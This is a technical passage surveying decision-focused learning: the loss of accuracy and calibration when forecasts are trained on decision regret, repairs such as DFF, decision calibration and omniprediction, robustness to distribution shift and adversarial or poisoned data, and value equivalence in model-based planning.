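When the objective is nonlinear, the best point forecast may not be the mean, even if the model is perfect. In the newsvendor example, decision training leads to a forecast of 80 when average demand is 50. That forecast is exactly right as an estimate of the 80th percentile of demand, and is far too high only if it is labeled as expected demand. The lines in the 20-point example, by contrast, don't make sense as estimates of any quantity.

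The problem does not arise if the forecaster reports a whole distribution and the optimizer minimizes expected cost under it. The three-line proof then applies, since it did not assume a linear objective, and the true distribution is among the best reports, though not the only one. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, a forecast that it will certainly be 80 leads to the same order as the true forecast. Determining every percentile would require shops with every possible ratio of costs.

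Sometimes no point forecast reliably leads to the best decision. Liu describes an investor who weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance. If the optimizer treats forecast returns as certain, it calculates zero variance and puts all the money into the asset with the highest forecast. Suppose two assets have independent returns with the same average and variance. The best portfolio holds half of each, but no forecast of the two returns makes that the optimizer's only choice. If the forecasts differ, all the money goes into the asset with the higher one, and if they are equal, every split is tied. Decision training can't fix this by adjusting the two forecasts, because the investor also needs a forecast of the risk.

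## Measured harm to accuracy and calibration, and repairs

A decision loss often permits forecasts far from the truth, and several studies have measured the size of these errors. In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks and random forests on four synthetic data sets, once for accuracy and once for decisions. For the decision versions, they trained the networks with SPO+ and chose the yes-or-no questions in the forests to reduce regret.

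| Data set | Model | Squared error, accuracy-trained | Squared error, decision-trained | Regret, accuracy-trained | Regret, decision-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow 1 | Neural network | 0.34 | 1.92 | 5.06% | 4.63% |
| Network flow 1 | Forest | 0.44 | 0.52 | 6.24% | 5.99% |
| Network flow 2 | Neural network | 0.61 | 1.80 | 9.44% | 9.43% |
| Network flow 2 | Forest | 0.58 | 0.64 | 8.70% | 8.49% |
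| Portfolio 1 | Neural network | 0.29 | 0.50 | 14.46% | 14.74% |
| Portfolio 1 | Forest | 0.46 | 0.48 | 23.21% | 22.50% |
| Portfolio 2 | Neural network | 0.45 | 0.71 | 21.98% | 23.55% |
| Portfolio 2 | Forest | 0.69 | 0.70 | 35.69% | 34.50% |

On the first network-flow data set, decision-focused training raised the neural network's squared error nearly sixfold and cut its regret by less than a tenth. On the second, the error tripled and the regret hardly changed. On the portfolios, both error and regret increased.

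The forests lost much less accuracy, between 2% and 17%, and their regret fell on all four data sets. A forest's forecast is an average of past costs, so decision training can change which cases the forest groups together but cannot move a forecast outside the range of costs in the data. The forests still made worse decisions than the networks on three of the four data sets.

### Inflated return forecasts

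Drift is easy to see in forecasts of share returns, because the plausible range is well known. Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, used daily data from 2010 to 2024 and trained a neural network to forecast the next day's returns for shares in the Dow Jones and S&P 100 indices. An optimizer then chose portfolio weights $w$, none negative and adding up to 1, to maximize

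$$\hat\mu^\top w - \lambda\, w^\top \Sigma\, w .$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the vector of forecast returns, and $\lambda$ is the investor's risk aversion. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which measures how the returns vary together, was estimated from past returns, so training changed only $\hat\mu$.

The training loss was $\alpha$ times regret plus $(1-\alpha)$ times squared error. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, regret on the test data fell and squared error rose. When the network was trained on squared error alone, its forecast errors for each share fluctuated around zero. Training on regret alone made it overestimate the shares with the largest portfolio weights and underestimate those with the smallest, throughout the test period. Its positive forecasts were then too high on average and its negative ones too low, so they were miscalibrated.

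The exaggerated differences led the optimizer to hold as few different shares as the rules allowed. With a 20% limit on any one share, it held exactly five, whatever the risk aversion. With accuracy-trained forecasts, it held 6.1 to 7.5 on average, and more as risk aversion rose. Without the limit, decision-trained forecasts led even the most cautious investor to put everything into one share. The decision-trained return forecasts also changed with the investor's risk aversion, although the shares' prospects did not depend on it.

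Lee and colleagues attribute the bias to the covariance matrix, but the constraints are a more likely source. Without constraints, the gradient of regret is the forecast error multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}/(2\lambda)$, a special case of the formula behind PEAR. Training therefore mixes the errors of related shares, but the gradient is zero only when the forecast is right, so it does not push a flexible model toward biased forecasts. With constraints, some changes to the forecast have no effect on the decision, such as further lowering the forecast for a share the investor already does not hold.

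The study calls these biases "features, not flaws", but its trading results only partly support that. It compared Sharpe ratios, which measure return per unit of risk, at five values of $\alpha$ for two indices and four levels of risk aversion. A mixture of the two losses had the highest ratio in six of the eight cases, and regret alone did in the other two. The ratio also jumped between neighbouring values of $\alpha$. For the S&P 100 at the lowest risk aversion, it was 0.39 at $\alpha = 0.75$ and 1.18 at $\alpha = 1$. Differences that large suggest that chance considerably affected the results.

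Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, found the same inflation in monthly forecasts. They trained a linear model with SPO+ on Dow Jones shares and on two groups of exchange-traded funds, and simulated monthly trading from 2020 to 2026. The forecast returns were far more spread out than both the actual returns and the forecasts of the same model trained for accuracy. Wang and Hasuike regard the outputs as scores that lead to decisions, not as calibrated forecasts.

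The portfolios were also unstable. Between 84% and 96% of the average portfolio changed each month, and raising the risk aversion from 0.1 to 50 made no real difference. Inflated forecasts can't be the main cause, because the accuracy-trained model's turnover was almost as high, between 83% and 94%. They may still contribute, since a trading fee of 0.5% matters little next to a forecast gain of 30%. At the lowest risk aversion, a strategy that used historical average returns changed about a fifth of its portfolio each month and had a higher Sharpe ratio than either trained model on all three data sets.

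### A battery and a price cap

Drift can stay harmless until another step uses the forecast. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) studies a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Prices in India's day-ahead market cannot exceed a regulatory cap, so an operator has good reason to cut any higher forecast down to the cap. This is called clipping, and it always brings the forecast closer to the actual price.

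Suppose the battery can buy one unit in the first period and sell it in the second, at a total trading cost of 4. The actual prices are 5 and 10, the forecasts are 7 and 14, and the cap is 10. The forecast gap of 7 exceeds the trading cost, so the battery trades and earns $10 - 5 - 4 = 1$. This is the most it could earn, so regret is zero. The SPO+ loss is also zero, because doubling the forecast errors gives prices of 9 and 18, at which trading is still best. Clipping changes the forecasts to 7 and 10, which lowers the mean squared error from 10 to 2. But the forecast gap is now only 3, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

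The forecasts can drift upwards because the decision barely depends on the general price level. A battery that loses no energy and ends the day with the charge it started with sells as much as it buys, so adding the same amount to every price does not change the profit from any schedule. The price level matters slightly for a battery that returns 85% of its energy, because adding 1,000 rupees to every price has the same effect as raising the cost of each unit bought by 150 rupees.

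SPO+ tends to favour a level that is too high. The doubled errors make price gaps look wider than they are, which leads to extra trading that a higher level discourages. On the Indian data, the best level for SPO+ was 573 rupees per megawatt-hour above the level from an ordinary regression. Moving to that higher level lowered the loss by only 0.3%.

The drift in actual training was much larger. In the first year, the average forecast was about 2,450 rupees too high, in a market capped at 12,000 rupees and later 10,000. Most of this error came from training too briefly on a loss that gives little information about the level. In one run, the intercept of the ordinary least squares model fell from 5,900 to 1,200 rupees between July and October 2022, while the decision-trained model's intercept fell only from 6,000 to 4,800. Increasing the training steps at each update from 150 to 5,000 reduced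 the error in the level to 427 rupees.

The table shows what different uses of the same briefly trained forecasts cost during that first year.

| Forecast | Annual regret per megawatt, rupees |
|---|---|
| Decision-trained, clipped at the cap | 652,000 |
| Decision-trained, not clipped | 564,000 |
| Decision-trained, with the regression's average for each day | 493,000 |
| Ordinary regression | 445,000 |

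Clipping did almost no harm on days when less than a quarter of the forecasts exceeded the cap. When more of them did, it flattened the peaks that the schedule depended on.

Training on clipped forecasts did not fix the problem, because a forecast above the cap gives no gradient. Mukherjee and Panda instead recommend *anchoring*, which keeps the decision-trained shape of the day's prices but takes their average from a separate model. When they trained the linear model this way, its first-year regret fell from 655,000 rupees to 486,000, which was still higher than the ordinary regression's regret.

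The drift did little harm over the following 1,158 days. The unanchored model's regret was 309,000 rupees and the regression's was 317,000, a difference that was not significant. The best decision-trained method, an anchored neural network, had a regret of 290,000. A simple average of three statistical forecasts had a regret of 243,000, though the comparison somewhat favours it because Mukherjee and Panda had found this average in earlier work on the same data. On 53 later days, no decision-trained method beat the regression. In a German test, where prices never reached their limits, the forecasts drifted by only about 3 euros per megawatt-hour and the unanchored model did as well as the anchored one.

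### Payoffs that reward calibration

Training on payoffs does not have to weaken the incentive for calibration. A language model could forecast the probability $q$ of an event and earn the profit from a bet on it, where a share costs $m$ and pays 1 if the event happens. If the model buys one share whenever $q$ exceeds $m$, the forecast affects its profit only through whether $q$ is above $m$, as with the concert organiser's threshold.

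Now suppose that it divides all its money between shares in the event and shares against it, in the proportions $q$ and $1-q$, and that its reward is the logarithm of the growth in its money. The reward is

$$\log\frac{q}{m} \;\text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \log\frac{1-q}{1-m} \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

The reward is the market's logarithmic score minus the model's, so the model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting the true chance. If the price is 0.30 and the true chance is 35%, reporting 35% gives an expected reward of about 0.006, while reporting 99% gives about $-2.3$. Even with this incentive, a model trained on too little data could be badly calibrated.

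### Clipping, rescaling and slower trading

Wang and Hasuike tested three corrections that don't change the training. Clipping limits every forecast monthly return to between $-10\%$ and $10\%$. Rescaling stretches or shrinks each month's forecasts so that the lowest becomes $-10\%$ and the highest $10\%$. Partial adjustment starts from an equal split and moves the portfolio only a tenth of the way towards the optimizer's choice each month.

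Suppose the forecasts for three funds are 40%, 25% and $-30\%$. Clipping turns them into 10%, 10% and $-10\%$, so the choice between the first two depends on the risk term. Rescaling gives 10%, 5.7% and $-10\%$. The first fund's forecast is then more than 4 percentage points above the second's, enough to outweigh the 1% cost of selling one fund and buying another.

In the simulations, clipping lowered monthly turnover to between 55% and 61%, while rescaling left it almost unchanged. Partial adjustment cut it to about 9%, or 6% with clipping, and usually gave much better returns than the uncorrected strategy. Some of that improvement may come from staying close to an equal split. Wang and Hasuike did not test an equal split by itself, or partial adjustment with the accuracy-trained model, so their results do not show how much.

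These corrections put forecasts into a plausible range but do not make them accurate. A clipped forecast of 10% can still be far too high, and in the battery example clipping removed the information the decision needed.

### Combining the two losses

One repair, used in the portfolio study, is to train on a weighted sum of regret and squared error. In the battery problem, adding the squared-error term moved the forecast level that minimizes the loss from 573 rupees too high to between 34 and 235 rupees too high, depending on the term's weight. It did not prevent the much larger drift caused by training too briefly.

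The weight is hard to choose because the two gradients can differ greatly in size. In a problem of dividing an advertising budget between websites, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, found that the accuracy gradient was often about 100 times as long as the decision gradient and usually conflicted with it in direction. For example, if the accuracy gradient is $(100, 0)$ and the decision gradient is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, their sum is $(99.4, 0.8)$, and a training step based on that sum would make the decisions worse.

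Their method first scales both gradients to length 1 and then adds them, which gives $(0.4, 0.8)$. A small step based on this direction reduces both losses. The general formula is

$$g = m\,\frac{\alpha\, u_{\text{acc}} + u_{\text{dec}}}{\|\alpha\, u_{\text{acc}} + u_{\text{dec}}\|},$$

where $u_{\text{acc}}$ and $u_{\text{dec}}$ are the scaled gradients and $m$ is the geometric mean of their original lengths. One version keeps $\alpha$ at 1. The other lets it fall towards zero, so that accuracy guides the early training and decisions the rest.

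On the advertising problem, normalized regret was 0.43 with accuracy training, 0.16 with decision training, 0.17 with the best fixed weighting and 0.10 with the guided gradient. On the knapsack problem with equal weights, an ordinary weighted sum did slightly better than the guided gradient, and on portfolios all methods were within about 0.02 of one another. Results varied a lot between runs, so some of these differences are uncertain.

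Jeon and colleagues report only regret, so it is unclear whether the forecasts became more accurate. The version with a fading $\alpha$ ends by training almost entirely on the decision loss, which leaves little to keep the forecasts close to the data. Keeping $\alpha$ at 1 leads towards a point where no small change reduces both losses, but the forecasts may still be much less accurate there.

### Limiting changes to an accurate model

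DFF, short for decision-focused fine-tuning, sets an explicit limit on the drift. It starts with a model trained for accuracy, leaves that model untouched, and trains a small network to multiply each of its forecasts by

$$1 - \epsilon + 2\epsilon\,\sigma(h(x)),$$

where $h(x)$ is the small network's output and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The multiplier therefore stays between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The original model can be a decision forest or a simulator, since training never has to differentiate through it.

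In the driver's problem, the forecasts of 10 minutes for A and 10.5 for B lead to the wrong route. With $\epsilon = 2\%$, the correction can raise the forecast for A to at most 10.2 and lower the one for B to no less than 10.29, so the driver still chooses A. With $\epsilon = 5\%$, the limits are 10.5 and 9.98, so the driver can switch to B. Yang and colleagues prove that the correction increases the root-mean-square error by at most $\epsilon$ times the typical (root-mean-square) size of the forecasts. Here, the maximum increase is about half a minute for $\epsilon = 5\%$.

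They tested the method on 102 days of data from the ride-hailing company DiDi, which has to divide a subsidy budget among 105 cities. The forecasts are of the subsidy conversion rate, meaning how well subsidies work in each city.

| Method | Regret | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, accuracy-trained | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network, SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| Boosted trees with DFF | 2.39% | 0.49 |

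DFF matched the SPO+ network's regret with about a quarter of its squared error. The actual conversion rates clustered around two values. The DFF forecasts reproduced both clusters, while the SPO+ forecasts formed only one.

In a second test, DFF corrected DiDi's own market simulator. Regret fell from 2.79% to 2.11%, and squared error hardly changed. DFF achieved most of the gain at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and larger values only added error. On the four synthetic data sets, regret fell by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Where the original model was poor, the limit on changes also kept DFF from matching a better one.

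### Decision calibration

The repairs so far train a forecast for one decision while keeping it close to the data. Another approach specifies what a forecast must get right for a set of decisions. Suppose the forecaster in the concert example reports a 99% chance of rain on every day when the true chance is 35%. The organiser correctly hires the marquee, but budgets for an average waste of \$3 when the actual average is \$195.

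*Decision calibration*, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) define in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, rules this out. Let $\hat p$ be the forecast probabilities, $\hat Y$ an outcome drawn from them, and $Y$ the real outcome. For every loss $L$ in a stated set, and every decision rule $\delta$ that is best for some loss in the set, the forecast must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \delta(\hat p))\big].$$

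Users can calculate the left-hand side, and so their average loss, before they know any outcomes. The condition also guarantees that they can't do better by following a rule designed for a different loss in the set. If the set contains every decision with a given number of actions, the forecasts must be right on average among the cases that lead to the same action.

Full calibration needs much more data than decision calibration. It requires that, among all cases given the same list of probabilities, the outcomes occur at those rates. If a model forecasts which of three diseases a patient has and rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible lists. With ten diseases there are 92,378, and each list that occurs needs enough cases of its own. Checking decision calibration for a single choice among three treatments, with the same ten diseases, takes only 30 averages, one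 for each pair of disease and treatment. Zhao and colleagues show that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of classes, while the data needed for decision calibration, for everyone who chooses among a limited number of actions, grow only polynomially with the numbers of classes and actions.

The correction does not require retraining the model. If forecasts above the organiser's threshold average 70% and it rains on 45% of those days, we can subtract 25 points from each of those forecasts. Some will then fall below the threshold, so we have to repeat the check. In tests on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, Zhao and colleagues' recalibration algorithm led to better decisions and better estimates of the losses from those decisions than existing methods. It also improved accuracy.

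Like full calibration, decision calibration does not make a forecast informative. For example, a model that reports the overall frequency of rain every day is decision-calibrated. The guarantee also holds only on average over many cases, not for each patient or day.

### Omniprediction

*Omniprediction*, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a requirement that the forecast be useful. It compares the forecast with a family $H$ of rules that choose actions directly from the features. If $a_L(\hat p)$ is the best action under the forecast for loss $L$, an omnipredictor satisfies

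$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, a_L(\hat p(x)))\big] \le \min_{h \in H} \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, h(x))\big] + \varepsilon$$

for every loss in the set. Someone who trained a separate rule from $H$ for each loss would therefore gain at most $\varepsilon$ on any of them. Reporting the overall frequency of rain fails this test whenever some rule in $H$ makes good use of the weather data.

Gopalan and colleagues built omnipredictors using *multicalibration*, which requires that, among cases with the same forecast, the errors average zero and are unrelated to what each rule in $H$ recommends. With ten forecast levels and 1,000 rules, this takes 10,000 checks. The same cases can be used to check many rules, so the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of rules, but each forecast level needs enough cases of its own. In 2025, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim reduced the data needed for yes-or-no outcomes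 and a broad class of losses to nearly the amount needed to learn for a single loss.

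## Distribution shift and adversarial data

Decision calibration and omniprediction guarantee good results only when new cases resemble the training data. *Distribution shift* means that the data in use differ systematically from the training data. The features can shift, as when a model trained on summer days is used in winter. The relation between features and costs can shift, as when roadworks slow a route in all weather. The decision problem can also change, through a new constraint or price, while everything the model forecasts stays the same. Decisions can also cause shifts, which raise separate problems.

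### Forecasts that were good enough

When route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 9, a forecast of 2 minutes for B has no regret and a forecast of 10.5 has a regret of 1. If a bypass then cuts A's time to 5 minutes and the driver knows it, the forecast of 2 still sends the driver along B, which takes 4 minutes longer. Forecasts of 10.5 and 9, the accurate value, both lead to A. Training on regret did not favor 9 over 2, because every past choice compared B with a route that took 10 minutes. The models for ARMMAN's calls had the same weakness when the number of calls changed.

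A shift in the features can do similar harm. Suppose B takes 3 minutes on dry days, 6 in light rain, 9 in moderate rain and 12 in heavy rain, while A always takes 10. All past days were dry or had light rain. A straight line fitted to them by least squares correctly forecasts 12 for the first day of heavy rain. A line that forecasts 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the four kinds of weather also has zero regret on the past days, but a driver who relies on it in heavy rain takes B and loses 2 minutes.

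A change in how often familiar conditions occur is less dangerous. In the earlier example with four kinds of weather, the zero-regret line led to the right decision in all four, so it would do so in any mix. The least-squares line's average regret would double, from 0.5 to 1, if every day had light or moderate rain.

If the relation between features and costs shifts, forecasts that used to be accurate go wrong too. Suppose roadworks raise route B's time from 9 to 11 minutes while route A still takes 10. A previously accurate forecast of 9 and a decision-focused forecast of 2 both lead to B, which is now a minute slower than A. But a dispatcher who hears about the roadworks can add 2 minutes to the forecast. This raises the first forecast to 11, so the dispatcher correctly chooses A, but raises the second only to 4, so the dispatcher still chooses B. Mixing some squared error into the training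 loss would help in all three situations.

### Shifts that change no decision

Some large shifts do no harm. If all travel times triple, so that A takes 30 minutes and B takes 27, B is still the better route. Standard measures of the difference between two distributions, which Liu calls "decision blind", don't reflect this. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Tripling both times gives a Wasserstein distance of 26.9, while raising B's time from 9 to 10.5 gives only 1.5 and changes the best route. Total variation is at its maximum of 1 in both cases.

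A decision-focused distance replaces the distance moved with the regret that the move causes:

$$D(P, Q) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,c') \sim \pi}\left[\text{Regret}(c, c')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all the ways of pairing outcomes from the old distribution $P$ with outcomes from the new one $Q$, and $c$ is treated as the forecast. Two cost vectors in the same cone have zero regret, so the tripled times are at distance 0 from the old ones. The small change in B's time gives a distance of 0.5.

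Liu traces the idea of comparing distributions by their decision costs to Bertsimas and Mundru, who used it to replace a long list of scenarios with a short one. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) relates a decision-focused distance to total variation and the Wasserstein distance. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (2024) compares data sets by their features, outcomes and decisions together, to judge before training how well a decision-trained model will transfer from one data set to another.

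A distance that pairs individual outcomes can be zero even when the best decision has changed. Suppose the closures at the level crossing get longer, so that B takes 40 minutes instead of 25 on one day in five and still takes 5 on the others. Pairing short days with short days and closure days with closure days causes no regret, because B is still faster than A on short days and slower on closure days. But A is now faster on average, so a driver who has to choose in advance should switch to it.

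Data at about the same Wasserstein distance from the training data can do very different amounts of harm. In *3D-Learning*, Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) trained a model to forecast the workload of a service that runs language models, so that its operator could reserve the right amount of computing capacity. The training data were conversations from 2023. Conversations and coding requests from 2024 were about equally far from the training data, at distances of 0.096 and 0.101, but a decision-trained model had a regret of 10% on the conversations and 61% on the coding requests. Its regret was 13% on new conversations from 2023, which had almost no shift.

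### When an adversary moves the outcomes

Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues, in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, study the most harmful change in outcomes of a given size. They treat the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The learner commits to a forecast, which determines the decision. An imaginary adversary then moves the true outcome by up to a distance $r$ in whatever direction makes that decision perform worst. The change happens after training, so the training data are intact.

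The ice cream shop example shows when preparing for this helps. Each unit short costs 8 and each unsold unit costs 2. The shop correctly expects a demand of 50, but an adversary can move it by 10. If the shop orders 50, the adversary raises demand to 60 and the shop loses 80. If it orders 56, it loses at most 32, at a demand of either 40 or 60, but it loses 12 if demand stays at 50. If short and unsold units both cost 5, no order would protect the shop better than 50. Johnson-Yu and colleagues prove more generally that, for perfect models, preparing for a shift can help only if some directions of change do more harm than others at the best decision.

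They add this preparation to both kinds of training. The robust decision-focused method minimizes the worst-case cost directly, so with a perfect model its worst case can't be higher than that of the robust two-stage method. Their proof that it can be strictly lower assumes that the robust two-stage model keeps forecasting the original outcome, which it would not do in the shop's case. While the adversary raises demand to 60, a forecast just below 56 has an error of about 4 and a forecast of 50 has an error of 10, so both methods choose nearly the same order.

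The experiments are better evidence. They cover four tasks with 30 runs each, using models too simple to fit the data perfectly. In one task, a hospital had to choose a number of overflow beds, and having too few was much worse than having too many. Ordinary decision-focused training did better than either two-stage method, including the robust one, because it had learned to overestimate demand and the spare beds also absorbed the shift. Making decision-focused training robust improved its decisions significantly only when the shifts were large. Decision-focused training also did better when a linear model was used to pick the most useful of several resources. The other two tasks had symmetric objectives. The methods performed similarly at choosing websites for advertisements, but robust training helped with portfolios, which the theory for perfect models does not predict. The decision-trained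 models had larger forecast errors in all four tasks.

In these main tests, the robust models trained against shifts of the same size as those they later faced. When Johnson-Yu and colleagues varied the training and test shift sizes separately, the robust decision-focused method sometimes did worse than the robust two-stage method. They attribute this to guarding against shifts that did not occur.

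### Attacks on inputs and training data

An attacker may instead change the inputs. In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) trained ten decision-focused methods and a two-stage model on the Irish knapsack problem, portfolios and the Warcraft maps, then attacked them. The attack moves every input by the same small amount, each in the direction that raises a chosen loss. That loss is the forecast error in one version of the attack and regret in the other.

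On the larger of two knapsack problems, Farhat tested the two-stage model only against the attack on forecast error, and it was among the four models whose decisions held up best. The decision-focused models with the lowest regret before the attacks withstood that attack best but were the most vulnerable to the attack on regret. SPO+ followed this pattern. On the portfolio and map problems, where the forecasts were close to the true values, all the models held up fairly well against both attacks. Farhat concludes that models are more vulnerable when they reach good decisions through forecasts far from the truth.

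That explanation is plausible, but the three problems differ in many other ways. The attack on regret also depends on each method's training gradient. Black-box interpolation, which looked robust on the knapsacks and maps, often has a gradient of zero, and the attack then leaves the input unchanged. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from a weak attack.

In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker alters the training data. *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making* (Kinsey, Tuck and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who changes the features of past cases by limited amounts to spoil a later decision. The attacker chooses the changes by differentiating through the whole training process. This is much harder when each training step contains an optimization problem, and direct attacks on decision-focused models were unreliable. Raising the limit on the changes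 often made the attack less effective.

The difficulty of attacking a decision-focused model directly offers little protection, because changes designed to mislead a two-stage model, an easier target, also misled the decision-focused one. The tests, described in Kinsey's *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making* (2024), used synthetic data with 250 or 750 training cases and portfolios of 50 shares, and averaged results over only five random seeds. In another test, on matching scientific articles, the decision-focused model seemed more vulnerable to direct attack than the two-stage model. Kinsey and colleagues think this is probably because its decisions were worth more before the attack, between 2.65 and 4.59, compared with between 2.37 and 2.90 for the two-stage model.

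### Noisy records and faulty inputs

Past data can be misleading even without an attacker or a shift. Regret compares a decision with the best one in hindsight, which may differ from the best one on average, as in the level crossing example. *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith) proposes three losses that stay closer to expected regret than regret calculated from individual records does. *Generalized Decision Focused Learning under Imprecise Uncertainty* (Shariatmadar, Yorke-Smith and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results, reporting that the new losses lowered test regret on routing and machine scheduling without making each pass over the data slower. The losses correct for randomness and scarce data, but not for changes in conditions after training. With plentiful, clean data they should have little to correct, and changing the training target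 could do more harm than good.

*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) deals with features that are wrong when the decision is made, such as regional weather data that miss local conditions. For each past case, the loss is the highest regret that any feature error of a given size could cause. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan replace this loss with a convex upper bound, much as SPO+ replaces regret.

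Training against faulty reports can lead to worse decisions when the reports are correct. Take the earlier example of the driver whose time on B is 3, 6, 9 or 12 minutes depending on the rain, and suppose that all four kinds of weather are now equally common in the training data and that the weather report may be off by one step. The accurate line then loses 1 minute when moderate rain is reported as heavy and 2 minutes when heavy rain is reported as moderate, so its average worst-case regret is 0.75. The line that forecasts 2, 3, 4 and 5 always leads the driver to take B, which loses 2 minutes in heavy rain and none otherwise, so its average worst-case regret is 0.5. Training against faulty reports therefore favours the inaccurate line. If the reports are in fact correct, that line still has an average regret of 0.5, while the accurate one has none.

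Caunhye and colleagues derive conditions that their method must meet to beat ordinary SPO training, though meeting them does not guarantee an improvement. In tests on a network flow problem, they report consistently better results on new data and more stable training.

### Training on generated worst cases

*Distributionally robust* training prepares for a whole family of possible shifts. It looks for the forecaster $h$ with the lowest cost under the worst distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of the training distribution $P_0$:

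$$\min_h \; \max_{P:\, D(P, P_0) \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_P\left[\text{cost of the decision based on } h(x)\right].$$

The distance $D$ determines which shifts the forecaster prepares for. With the common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the worst-case distribution can only reweight the recorded cases. If B never took more than 9 minutes in the records, no reweighting produces a day when it takes 12. The Wasserstein distance allows new values, but the worst-case distribution is then hard to find, and the usual approximations can make training too cautious.

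Wen and colleagues search for the worst case with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. They first train it on the real records. They then adjust it to produce data on which the current forecaster leads to bad decisions, with a penalty that grows if the model strays too far from the records. The forecaster trains on the generated data, and the cycle repeats.

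The table shows regret as a share of the best achievable result in the capacity problem. All the methods were trained on the 2023 conversations with a decision loss.

| Test data | Wasserstein distance from training data | Ordinary decision-focused | KL-robust | Wasserstein-robust | 3D-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 2023 | 0.0001 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Conversations, 2024 | 0.096 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
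| Code, 2023 | 0.146 | 39.9% | 29.7% | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Code, 2024 | 0.101 | 61.0% | 45.6% | 62.7% | 27.8% |
| Code, 2023 and 2024 | 0.157 | 68.3% | 50.7% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Code, 2023, and conversations, 2024 | 0.136 | 17.9% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 7.0% |
| Code and conversations, 2024 | 0.069 | 43.6% | 30.7% | 39.8% | 18.1% |

All three robust methods beat ordinary decision-focused training even on the unshifted data, the 2023 conversations. This is probably because the 751 training sequences were too few for the network, so the extra data helped on both shifted and unshifted data. Just adding copies of the records with 5% of the values blanked out cut the average regret from 36% to 28%, compared with 16% for 3D-Learning.

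The table has no two-stage model, but Wen and colleagues tested a version of 3D-Learning that trains on squared error. The decision-focused version was 6.1% better on average. It was slightly worse on the unshifted data, on the 2024 conversations and on the combined code data, which were the furthest from the training set. Most of the gain in these tests therefore came from the generated data rather than from the decision loss.

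Regret also depends on the budget $\epsilon$. When the budget was below the best value, the generated data stayed too close to the records to prepare the forecaster for a shift. When it was above that value, the forecaster trained on conditions that never occurred, and regret rose again. Wen and colleagues could choose the budget by comparing results on several validation sets, but an operator who has no data from the changed conditions has to guess.

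### Updating as conditions change

Instead of preparing for a shift in advance, a planner can keep training the model as new data arrives. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), the planner updates the model after each decision, once the true costs are known. One of the paper's two algorithms, based on a standard technique called follow-the-perturbed-leader, looks for the model that would have done best so far, after adding random noise. The other takes a small gradient step after each round. In simulations, the approach beat online versions of both two-stage training and SPO, in stable and changing conditions.

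How quickly the forecasts recover depends on the loss. In the driver example, the forecast for B is 2 after A's time has fallen to 5. With a step size of 0.1, each SPO+ update raises the forecast for B by 0.2, so it takes 16 updates to pass 5 and correct the choice. Squared error makes larger corrections when the forecast is further off, so with the same step size the forecast passes 5 after three updates. Larger steps speed up the recovery, but in stable conditions they also make the forecasts follow random variation, which leads to worse decisions.

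This kind of learning assumes that the planner sees the costs of the options not taken. A driver who has switched to A no longer finds out how long B takes, so would not notice if B became faster.

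## Models trained for planning over time

In many problems, each decision changes the situation for the next one. A shop's order today, for example, affects its stock tomorrow. To plan ahead, the shop needs a model of how the system responds to each action. This model replaces the cost forecast, and a planning program replaces the optimizer.

### Right values from wrong predictions

A *Markov decision process* describes such a problem with a set of states and a set of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ chooses an action in every state. Its value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards, with each reward discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. ARMMAN's weekly choice of mothers was a problem of this kind.

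Planning programs often calculate values by repeating the *Bellman update*, which turns a trial function $v$ into a better estimate:

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, v(s').$$

The probabilities affect the result only through the average of $v$ over the next states, so an error that leaves this average unchanged does no harm. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a definition on this fact. Two models, with updates $T_\pi$ and $\tilde T_\pi$, are *value-equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if

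$$T_\pi v = \tilde T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V .$$

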